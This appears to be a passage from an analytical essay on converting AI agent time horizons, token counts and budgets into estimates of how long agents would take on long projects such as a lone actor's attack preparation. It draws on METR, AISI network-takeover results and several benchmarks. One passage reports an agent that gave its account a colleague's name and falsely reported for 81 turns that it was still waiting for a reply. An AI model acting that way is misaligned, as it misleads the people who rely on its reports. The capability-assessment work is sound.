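To test the curve on held-out data, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The curves were more accurate than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems that are now several years old, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curves and the straight line nearly coincide. Assessors of current agents can therefore use METR's simpler formula with little loss of accuracy, as long as they stay within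 the range of the data.

The curve describes only an average. Nguyen and Fithian model a task's difficulty as the value predicted from its human time, plus one deviation for its family and another for the task itself. A four-hour task from a family that suits AI can therefore be easier for AI than a one-hour task from another family. These deviations mostly cancel when METR averages over 228 tasks, but a single project could still fall far above or below the curve.

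Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of general ability, *α*, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly once both are on the same scale (R² = 0.996). METR's figures thus rank the systems very well by ability on this kind of task, though it is less certain that a label such as "five hours" is right for a given level of ability.

Errors in the human times mainly affect this label. If METR had made every human time 2.3 times too long, log₂ *t* would shift by the same amount for every task, so each horizon would also be 2.3 times too long but the doubling time would stay the same. This is why the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's LessWrong reanalysis, which found a possible error of that size in either direction. With such an error, Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 320 minutes could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.3 hours. Random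 errors matter much less, and allowing for them widened the confidence intervals by only 14%.

Leaving out failed human attempts lowers the horizons, much as early arrests shorten recorded preparations. An engineer who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five, but METR's geometric mean excludes him and so covers only the faster people. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the short ones, which could also change the doubling time. The reanalysis is a single forum post, and its author says that AI wrote practically all the code. The exact percentages depend on that code, but the arithmetic behind the 2.3-fold shift doesn't.

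*BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human task time from model performance. It first estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it. It then uses tasks with known human times to relate difficulty to hours, and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. This relationship makes it possible to estimate a human time for a task that no person has attempted. *BRIDGE* estimates that the horizon doubles about every six months, which is slower than METR's recent rates.

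This would be very useful for long projects, because timing people on them is expensive. But the inference is weakest where time and difficulty are least closely related. If Nguyen and Fithian are right about the flat stretch, a task of that difficulty could take a person 2 minutes or 30, and no amount of data from models would settle which. The method also can't show that human time is a good measure of difficulty on new kinds of task, because it assumes this. And if every model fails a task, the results set no upper limit on its difficulty, so *BRIDGE* can't determine whether it would take a person two weeks or two years.

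### Other kinds of work and the objections to the method

Human time predicts AI success less well outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Cheng, 2025) compared several fields and found that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, an agent that can do four-hour software tasks would manage only tasks of about two and a half to six minutes when it has to read a screen and click. In video understanding, how long a task takes people hardly predicted whether the AI succeeded. A horizon has little meaning in that case, because the agent may fail a one-minute task and pass a one-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result by Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a wide range of ordinary paid work.

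An assessor could split a preparation by kind of work and look up a horizon for each part, instead of converting the whole with one horizon. But no one has measured horizons for much of the work the lone-actor studies describe, such as raising money or visiting a place.

Some of the comparisons between fields are also weak. In a comment at Transformer, an online publication about AI, Nathan Witkin objects that many of their human times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, and that AI companies train their models specifically for these benchmarks. He is right that several benchmarks with the same faults can't confirm one another. But fairly bad guesses could not explain the difference of 40 to 100 times, though they could explain one of two or three times.

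In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more broadly that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people, because the tasks are unrealistic and the people METR timed were a small, biased sample drawn from its own circles. Much of his argument relies on differences between the tasks and real work that Kwa, West and colleagues had listed themselves: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

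For lone actors, the most important difference from METR's tasks may be that some mistakes can't be corrected. A programmer whose code fails can fix it and run it again, and so can an agent. Someone whose plan depends on secrecy may get no second attempt if another person notices an error. If a project has 20 steps that allow no retry, an agent that gets each one right 95% of the time completes all of them only 36% of the time. The same agent would score highly on METR's tasks, because it could correct most of its mistakes along the way.

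The other items on the list don't all support the same conclusion. For example, the absence of other agents matters little for a project that one person carried out alone. Witkin's complaint about the sample is also less damaging than he suggests. If METR's engineers were unusually fast or slow, the horizons would shift by some factor, and 2.3 is a reasonable guess at its size. That shift would matter for a precise conversion, but it would not make the results worthless.

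His criticism of the automatic scoring has held up best. METR's tests in November found weaker results when people judged the work. OpenAI estimates a 35% success rate for its own research on tasks that take humans four to eight hours, which is lower than the benchmark would suggest for its newest models.

Kwa claims less for the method than many of its users do. For example, Kwa does not treat a horizon as a measure of how much faster a person works with AI. Estimating that would require knowing how long a task of a given length takes with the help of an AI of a given horizon, and Kwa says this would need much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from programming tools. Converting preparation time raises a similar problem. The horizon gives a success rate for an agent working alone on one task, so converting a record of someone who had help, or who used an agent for part of the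 work, needs a different kind of evidence. The method does support comparisons of AI systems on similar tasks and rough estimates of how long those tasks take people.

### The limit of the measured range

Even these rough statements cover only projects that are short compared with those in the preparation records. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them. The longest take about 30 hours. The November update extends to "about a working week", which is still only around 40 hours. The doubling time doesn't depend on whether anyone has timed people on much longer tasks.

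By comparison, the slower group of lone actors began practical preparation an average of four years before the attack. The hours they worked are unknown, but the 1,040 hours in the example equal 26 working weeks. Agents have completed some well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months, so a week is not a ceiling. However, these individual successes don't give a success rate for projects of that length.

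Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight line should continue beyond the present tasks. Difficulty could rise faster once projects become too big for an agent to keep track of, or hardly rise at all if most long projects are many short ones in a row. To find out, METR would have to time people on enough long projects to fit a curve, which would take many more than one. Four attempts at a single 1,040-hour task would cost $624,000, at the $150 an hour that METR uses elsewhere, and occupy four professionals for half a year.

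## Records of agent runs, from steps and tokens to clock time

METR doesn't publish how long the agents took in its timed experiments, so run times have to come from logs. Agent programs usually record the time, tokens and tool calls for every step, so their logs are far more detailed than any record of human preparation.

### The duration formula

For one agent instance:

clock time = Σ over steps (output tokens ÷ generation speed + tool time) + waiting time

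Output tokens are the tokens the model writes in a step, including its reasoning, and generation speed is how many it writes per second. Tool time is how long the step's tool calls take. Waiting time means the same as it does for a person. The times for each step are added together because the model usually needs the result of one step before it can choose the next.

The formula leaves out the tokens the model reads, although they far outnumber the tokens it generates. According to *Held While Waiting* (2026), a study of the computing resources that waiting agents tie up, the duration of a model call depends on how many tokens the model generates, not how many it reads.

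As an illustration, suppose a task would take a person 20 hours, and the model writes 60 tokens a second. Writing the output would take the agent about 56 minutes if it needs 200,000 tokens, or about 9.3 hours if it needs 2 million. The formula doesn't use the 20 hours, which only help estimate how many tokens the agent will need. Depending on that estimate, the agent is either about 22 times as fast as the person or about twice as fast, not counting tool time.

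### Measured speeds and tool times

The best measurements come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which released logs of everyday work with Codex and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The logs cover 43 developers, 4,265 sessions and about 357,000 steps, from September 2025 to June 2026. The median speed was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, both below the 60 assumed above. Writing 2 million tokens would take 11.9 hours at Claude's speed and 16.4 hours at Codex's. The logs don't cover models released since June.

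Both speeds include the delay before the model writes its first token. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimated this delay at 3.1 seconds a step, after which the model wrote 61.3 tokens a second. The median Codex step had 184 output tokens, which take 3 seconds to write, so the delay accounted for about half of the model's time on such a step. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) therefore includes the delay as a separate term in its model of agent run time.

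With that term, clock time depends on the number of steps as well as the number of tokens. At Codex's speed, 200,000 output tokens take about 110 minutes in steps of 184 tokens, but about an hour in steps of 2,000.

Tools took even more time than the models did. Across all the requests in the logs, the agents worked for 2,783 hours, with 59.8% of the time in tools and 41.0% in generation (the two overlap slightly). They wrote 186.9 million tokens, so each million took about 14.9 hours, including tool time. At this rate, the illustrative task takes 3 hours with 200,000 output tokens and 30 hours with 2 million, which is longer than the person takes.

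For an unsupervised agent, 30 hours is probably too high, because the tool time in the logs includes time spent waiting for a developer to answer a question or approve a command. In the Codex calls with detailed timings, 18.6% of the time fell outside tool execution, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain part of this.

The share of run time spent on tools also depends on the task. *SPORK* (2026) found that tools took 19% of the run time on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require web searches, and 37% on BrowseComp, which also involves reading web pages. On DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that agents spent 96–98% of their time running the model. *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed coding tasks that took 5 to 11 minutes. Tools took 13–24% of that time, and starting up the agent and its software environment took 31–48%. Because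 start-up time is fixed, it would be a small share of a run lasting many hours.

In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute made up 85% of total tool time. The median call took 0.3 seconds and the mean was 18.4 seconds, so multiplying the number of steps by the median would give a total that is far too low.

Tool time also limits how much a faster model can shorten a run. *Timely Machine* (2026) uses *m* for the ratio of tool time to generation time in a step, so a step lasts (1 + *m*) times as long as its generation. If generation becomes *k* times as fast, the run shrinks to (1/*k* + *m*) / (1 + *m*) of its former length. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, *m* is about 1.46, so a model ten times as fast would shorten the runs by only 37%. If every step needs a five-minute test, the agent can complete at most 12 steps an hour, however fast the model is.

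Waiting for people took much longer than either. An average session stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the agent worked for about 40 minutes of that and spent most of the rest waiting for the developer's next message. A session's elapsed time is therefore about as poor a guide to the agent's work as a preparation span is to a person's effort.

### Parallel tool calls within one instance

An agent can shorten its tool time by making several calls in parallel in the same step. The tool time for that step is then the length of the longest call instead of the sum of all the calls. Calls of 2, 5 and 60 seconds take 67 seconds in sequence and 60 in parallel, a small saving because one call takes most of the time. Running two slow calls in parallel saves much more.

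Only independent calls can run in parallel, however. An agent that has to read an error message to know which file to open can't do both at once. *SPORK* reports that only 15–25% of tool calls on GAIA and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, could run in parallel with the call before them. If all calls were equally long, overlapping every one of these would cut tool time by 15–25%. In runs like Zhu and colleagues', where tools take 60% of the time, that would make the whole run 9–15% shorter. Their agents made little use of even this limited parallelism, averaging 1.2 tool calls per step.

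An agent can also start a slow program and do something else while it runs. This appears to have been uncommon in the Codex logs, where about 89% of the execution time went to a tool that mainly waits for an earlier command to finish.

The savings can be larger for waits outside the computer. If an agent has five enquiries to send and each takes two days to answer, it can send them all in one step and wait two days instead of ten. But if each answer determines the next enquiry, the wait is still ten days. A person can also send all five at once, so a human record may already include this overlap. Applying the saving again when converting the record would underestimate the agent's time.

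*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on ordinary desktop software, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with and without the option to send several actions to one computer at once. With this option, the agent averaged 103 steps per task instead of 190.5 and wrote 14% fewer tokens. The clicks presumably still happened one after another, as there is only one screen, but the model saved time because it didn't have to look at the screen and reason after every click.

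### Tokens and steps per human hour

*OSWORLD 2.0* also gives human times and agent counts for the same tasks, which few other sources do. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The table shows per-task averages for three of the settings tested. I divided the tokens by 1.6 to get tokens per hour of human time, and estimated the agents' clock time from Zhu and colleagues' median speeds plus the three-second pause that the benchmark inserts after each action.

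| Agent | Steps | Output tokens | Output tokens per human hour | Estimated clock time | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 95 | 37,100 | 23,000 | 26 minutes | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 318 | 150,500 | 94,000 | 70 minutes | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 103 | 224,000 | 140,000 | 104 minutes | 20.6% |

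The rates are rough because each is an average divided by a median, and the speeds come from different work. Even so, the agent that completed the most tasks took about as long as a person, and the fastest one took about a quarter of the human time. At these rates, a 20-hour task would take between 460,000 and 2.8 million output tokens, so the earlier guess of 200,000 was probably low for this kind of work.

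Most of these runs failed, but METR's phrase "several times faster" covers only successful runs, which may need far fewer tokens. On one task in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, successful runs used about a quarter as many tokens as failed ones. A conversion rate based only on successful runs would therefore make agents look faster than the table does. It would also mislead anyone planning a run, because they can't know in advance whether it will succeed.

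Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. *OSWORLD 2.0* sorts tasks into those that take a person less than 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the short tasks and on none of the long ones. They took 301–450 steps on 18.9% of the short tasks and 42.9% of the long ones.

Human time was a weaker guide to whether agents would do well. Of the tasks that take a person more than 2 hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, meaning that five models averaged less than 0.3 of the available points. But 44.4% of the tasks under 30 minutes were hard for them too, and only 11.1% were easy. In one task, a person can close a moving pop-up window without thinking, but the agent clicks where the window was in the last screenshot. About 70% of the benchmark's tasks take a person more than an hour, so the group of short tasks is small,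 and a few more could easily shift its percentages.

In software, human time is also only loosely related to token use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems, using experts' estimates of how long each would take a human. The rank correlation between estimated time and tokens used was only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The experts estimated time in broad bands, which probably lowers the correlation somewhat, but not enough to explain why problems with such different ratings were out of order.

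The number of tokens an agent uses varies between runs on the same problem. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's highest-token run typically used about twice as many tokens as its lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Runs that used more tokens weren't reliably better, and in them the agent often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

The agent program that runs the model can affect token use more than any of the factors above. *SWE-Marathon* ran GPT-5.5 in two agent programs, and the median number of tokens per run, including those the model read, was 0.40 million in one and 4.8 million in the other. An exchange rate in tokens therefore applies only to a specific model in a specific program.

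Measuring task length in reasoning tokens, the part of the output in which a model works out what to do, would avoid the need for the human estimates. Fitting the usual success curve to these lengths would give a reasoning-token horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds on half of tasks. Dividing this horizon by the generation speed gives a time. For example, 100,000 tokens take about 37 minutes at the overall speed of 45 tokens a second in Zhu and colleagues' logs.

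But the token count would have to come from a separate reference model, because an agent that gets stuck writes more, and its own count would partly measure its failure. A human record also can't be matched to a reasoning-token horizon unless somebody has timed people on the same tasks. The reasoning-token horizon is therefore a useful supplement to the human-time horizon but can't replace it.

### Why no single count measures length

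*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 98 actions that lasted 22 minutes. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague where some code was, copy the code and start a server. Instead it gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The new name and the message were the only changes it made to anything outside itself.

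Neither the number of actions nor the number of changes to the outside world shows how much work this task required. The agent took enough actions to suggest a substantial piece of work, although almost nothing happened. It made only two outside changes, which would suggest a tiny task, but those changes did the damage. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the actual length of a run, and note that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty.

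Such failures raise token counts more than step counts. At the 1,000 tokens a step of the earlier rereading example, an agent that takes 20 steps reads 210,000 tokens, and one that takes 80 steps reads 3.24 million, about 15 times as many for four times the steps. Anyone who measured length by total tokens would conclude that the second agent had done 15 times as much work on the same task.

Steps are just as uneven. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) limited its agents by time instead of steps, because one step could be a quick look at a file and another the training of a model. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) argues against clock time, because it mixes the model's speed with the speed of tests and other software, and prefers the total number of tokens read and written. Slow software doesn't affect that total, but the same text is counted each time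 the model rereads it. In *SWE-Marathon*, text that the models wrote made up only about 0.5% of all tokens.

The number of actions a task requires is a more promising measure. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein says METR's human times are partly meant to capture something like this number, but that it is very hard to define in practice. A click and a 300-line program could each count as one action.

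Which count to use depends on what the assessor wants to know. Output tokens and tool time determine how long a run takes, while rereading strongly affects its price. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, rereading made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, compared with 11.2% for output. The number of changes an agent makes outside its own computer may best indicate how many chances other people have to notice the agent.

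### Context limits, summaries and memory

An agent fast enough for a long project could still lose track of it, because the project's text soon outgrows the context window. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the context usually grew by about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens a step and rarely exceeded 231,000 tokens in Codex or 918,000 in Claude Code.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 take around 60 steps per human hour in the table above. At that rate, a 20-hour task takes about 1,200 steps and produces about 2.2 million tokens of text, enough to fill Codex's context window nine or ten times and Claude's two or three times. A 1,040-hour task would fill Codex's window almost 500 times. These estimates hold only if every step in a long project adds as much text as the steps in the logs. An agent that deletes old tool results would need fewer windows.

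Few real sessions come close to this. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and the longest had more than 30. In 86.5% of cases, compaction happened while the agent was in the middle of its work, when losing a detail could directly affect the next step.

Repeated summaries can lose details that a single summary keeps. If a detail had a 98% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have an 83% chance of surviving nine and almost no chance of surviving 500. The 98% is invented, but any constant rate of loss becomes serious over enough compactions. An agent avoids this loss if it identifies the detail as important, saves it in a file and later checks the file.

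*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents often forgot information from early in a task if they had kept it only in compressed reasoning. On the expense claim, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence correctly but got exact daily allowances and attachments wrong in the final form.

A larger context window doesn't necessarily solve this, because agents also overlook information they still have. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, nearly all of them short enough to fit in a current context window. In 72%, evidence against the agent's mistake had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model labeled the runs, with only partial checks against human labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Similarly, agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort detecting and repairing their own errors.

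*Stateless Language Agents* notes that a growing history can degrade an agent's behaviour, for instance by leading it to give up a long search too early. In one system it discusses, a restarted agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop, and mostly made the same decision again. Long contexts also slow generation. Codex's median speed fell from about 43 to 29 tokens a second as its context grew from roughly 20,000 to 185,000 tokens.

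The fall in success on longer tasks is harder to interpret. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take longer than 163 minutes. Longer tasks have more text to remember and more requirements to satisfy, and the results don't show how much each contributes to the fall.

A person who works on something for months also forgets most of the details and relies on notes. But he usually keeps a general understanding of the project, may remember why he made a decision even if he never wrote it down, and has a good chance of noticing if a note is wrong. After a compaction, an agent can check a mistaken summary only against saved files or the outside world, and it may see no reason to do so.

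Early in a project, the model has the advantage because it starts with a great deal of general knowledge that a person would have to learn. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, compared multiplying two two-digit numbers with solving a simple differential equation. People who know how to do them may need about the same time for each, but the differential equation takes much more prior study. METR's human times exclude that study by design, since METR wants to measure something other than expertise.

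A lone actor's effort hours include time spent learning what a professional already knows, which took 640 of the 1,040 hours in the earlier example. For an AI agent, much of that learning could take almost no clock time if the knowledge is in textbooks or on public websites. The agent would still have to find out facts about the particular project, and nothing in the model's training text is equivalent to practicing a physical skill. The exchange rates above apply only to the hours not spent on this learning, and a record that gives only the total doesn't show how many those are.

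## Budget experiments with more time, more money and more agents

Multiplying what an agent spends on a 20-hour task by 52 gives the cost of a 1,040-hour project only if the exchange rate stays the same as the amount of work grows. Experiments that give people and agents stated budgets can test this, and in most of them the rate changes.

### Research problems with a limit in hours

In November 2024, Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems that METR later included in its time-horizon tasks. Agents attempted the same problems as human experts, who worked on them for eight hours. Attempts get a score instead of a pass or fail, so the results can be plotted as a curve of score against time. The agents outscored the experts with a budget of two hours, but the experts scored higher with longer budgets.

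Wijk and colleagues built longer time budgets for agents by pooling short runs. For example, four two-hour runs count as eight hours, and the best of the four scores is the eight-hour result. Each run starts from scratch, whereas a person in the seventh hour can build on the work of the first six.

Pooling by itself produces diminishing returns. If scores from separate runs follow a normal distribution, the best of four runs is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 is 1.77 above it, so the second quadrupling of the budget adds only 0.74. Some of the agents' slowdown on RE-Bench may therefore come from pooling. Pooling is still reasonable for an agent that makes no further progress after an hour or two.

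In July 2026, METR still described agents in general as ahead of people at low budgets and behind at high ones. It cited PaperBench (2025), another benchmark of AI research work, as a second example. Results for later models often can't confirm this pattern. According to METR, the reports that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 compare the models with a threshold, such as the score people reach in a given number of hours. A model that passes an eight-hour threshold might be far ahead of people at 80 hours or far behind.

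### Where the two return curves cross

METR's expenditure horizon uses the whole curve and measures the budget in dollars. Let *A*(*x*) be the percentage improvement an agent achieves with *x* dollars, and let *c* be what a 1% improvement costs in human labour. If human improvement is proportional to spending, the expenditure horizon is the budget at which *A*(*x*) = *x* / *c*.

As an invented example, suppose an agent gains 0.5% from its first $500 and another 0.25% each time its budget doubles, while people gain 1% for every $2,500.

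| Budget | Agent's gain | People's gain | Human labour that would match the agent | Human dollars per agent dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.50% | 0.20% | $1,250 | 2.50 |
| $1,000 | 0.75% | 0.40% | $1,875 | 1.88 |
| $2,000 | 1.00% | 0.80% | $2,500 | 1.25 |
| $4,000 | 1.25% | 1.60% | $3,125 | 0.78 |
| $8,000 | 1.50% | 3.20% | $3,750 | 0.47 |

The curves cross at about $2,800. The last column is an exchange rate, which falls by a factor of five down the table even though the agent, problem and people stay the same.

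Once spending on the agent reaches about $900, well below $2,800, the next dollar spent on it brings the same gain as a dollar spent on people. Someone who can use both would switch to people at that point, saving about $880 compared with using human labour alone. METR calls this amount the cost saving and considers it closer to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, but finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

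METR found curves of roughly this shape when it ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun. It tested six models, each for up to five days and $10,000. The starting program was the contest's 78th record, which already included some improvements made by AI agents. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress; their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. The best two were Opus 4.8, which shortened training by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, which shortened it by about 1%.

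The human side of the comparison is less certain. METR's figure of $2,500 per 1% gained relies on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates of the work behind each change. The six changes the contributors discussed in detail took from about 4 to 53 hours per 1% gained. The average over long periods was much steadier, which is why METR uses a straight line to relate effort to gains. The figure also leaves out background thinking. One contributor estimated his at about 500 hours over a year, which would add 30% to METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone's work on the project.

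METR therefore recalculated the horizons with two other values for the human cost of a 1% improvement, which nobody has measured well. Opus 4.8's horizon rises from $3,300 to $14,400 if the improvement costs people $10,000, and falls to $120 if it costs them $1,000. At $150 an hour, the same five-day run is worth 96 human hours under the first assumption and 48 minutes under the second.

The horizon falls sharply at the low end because people would overtake the agent before it had found its main improvements. At the high end, the horizon is mostly the agent's final gain multiplied by the human cost. The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on any run, so it presumably depends on the assumption that further spending would have gained the agent almost nothing.

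Some of the gains were also of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others as brittle, for instance because they worked only at the exact target used for scoring. Counting only the accepted changes would lower Opus 4.8's horizon to roughly $2,000.

METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, though it doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the horizons much. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out the newest models of the time, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The dollar figures may therefore already be out of date.

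Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it twice often doesn't double the gain. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model. An agent can find only certain types of improvement, like someone who can reach only the lower branches, so a second run finds little that the first one missed. In this model, the agent's returns depend on how much agents have already worked on the problem, and earlier human work doesn't affect how the agent compares with a person.

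### Token budgets on a 32-step simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published results for much larger token budgets. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network that an agent has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

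In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions of the network. With up to 100 million tokens per run, Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. An earlier count in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 only two completions.

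If every run used its full budget, a success would take an average of 333 million tokens at a success rate of 3 in 10 and 167 million at 6 in 10. The tokens needed to do the same 20 human hours of work would have halved between two versions of one model. However, ten runs are too few to be sure that the newer version is better. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

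The budget mattered as much as the model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the network with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per human hour. This rate is far above those for desktop work in the previous section, mainly because AISI also counts the text that the model reads and rereads. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded a failure for every model.

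AISI also compared token use with human time across 289 shorter software and cybersecurity tasks. It took the cheapest successful run on each task and found that tokens rise with human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At 1.0, every human hour costs the same number of tokens. At 0.7, a task ten times as long needs only five times as many, so each hour costs half as much. (A footnote adds that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one billions, which is too steep an increase for these exponents.)

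The result is different if the agent has to succeed reliably. AISI estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The token budget per hour of time horizon therefore rises from about 1.25 million to 3.6 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Even so, the successful run that used the fewest tokens shows what a task can take when everything goes well, which is of little use to someone who needs the agent to succeed most of the time.

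AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AI agents' success rates on hard cybersecurity tasks rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Extra points are cheap at first but become very expensive, so AISI also looks at cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, cost per success first falls, because very short runs almost never succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

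The pattern doesn't hold for all kinds of work. METR (2026), in a note on measures of ability, lists equal gains per doubling and a power law as common patterns, but says there may be no consistent relationship. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with much larger budgets than usual. Dividing the average gains by the number of doublings gives about 3.5 percentage points per doubling for advanced mathematics, 2.8 for command-line tasks, 1.9 for expert exam questions, 0.3 for repairing large software projects and almost nothing for medical advice. The models differed widely, and the mathematics set had only 12 problems, so only the large differences between fields are meaningful.

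A curve can flatten because the model is too weak or because it has almost finished the task. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of the 32-step network, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low number of steps and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high number. Three models in between were still improving at 100 million tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a plateau for models from every release period it examines. Larger models gained more from each token on long, hard tasks. An exchange rate measured on one model therefore can't be applied to a later one by adjusting only for speed.

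Later models could also cost more to run. The philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the cost of running the best agents is growing faster than their time horizons, in which case having an agent do an hour of human work would cost more with each generation. The latest AISI results suggest the opposite. On Zero Energy, a harder simulated network, GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while its successor GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none of its completed runs, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports, so none of the budgets AISI tried was enough for that model.

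### Independent retries

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At Mythos Preview's first rate of 3 in 10 on the 32-step network, the chance of at least one success would be 83% in five runs (1 − 0.7⁵) and 97% in ten.

The formula is reasonable here because all ten runs faced the same network, and 30% is an estimate for that network. Benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks instead. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, sometimes succeeded on another third and never succeeded on the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, the average is 50%, but retries help much less than this average suggests.

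| Attempts per task | Tasks solved if each has a 50% chance | Tasks solved if a third always succeed, a third have a 50% chance and a third never succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% |

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. An operator with a new project doesn't know which third it is in. If the first five attempts fail, the project is probably in the last third, so a sixth attempt is a poor investment.

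The same assumption affects the choice between one long run and many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the short runs were independent, 25 of them would use the same 50 million tokens and have a 72% chance of at least one success, so they would be the better choice. But if short runs always solve the same one task in twenty and never the others, 25 of them still solve only 5% of the tasks.

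McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens for each option. They counted a task as solved by the ten shorter runs if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 41.7% | 60.6% |
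| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing software | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Splitting the budget into short runs helped a lot on questions that the model answers without tools, but little on work where each action depends on earlier ones. If ten independent runs each had an 11% chance of solving any given SWE-Bench Pro task, at least one run would succeed on about 70% of tasks. The short runs presumably each did better than 11%, so they must have failed largely on the same tasks.

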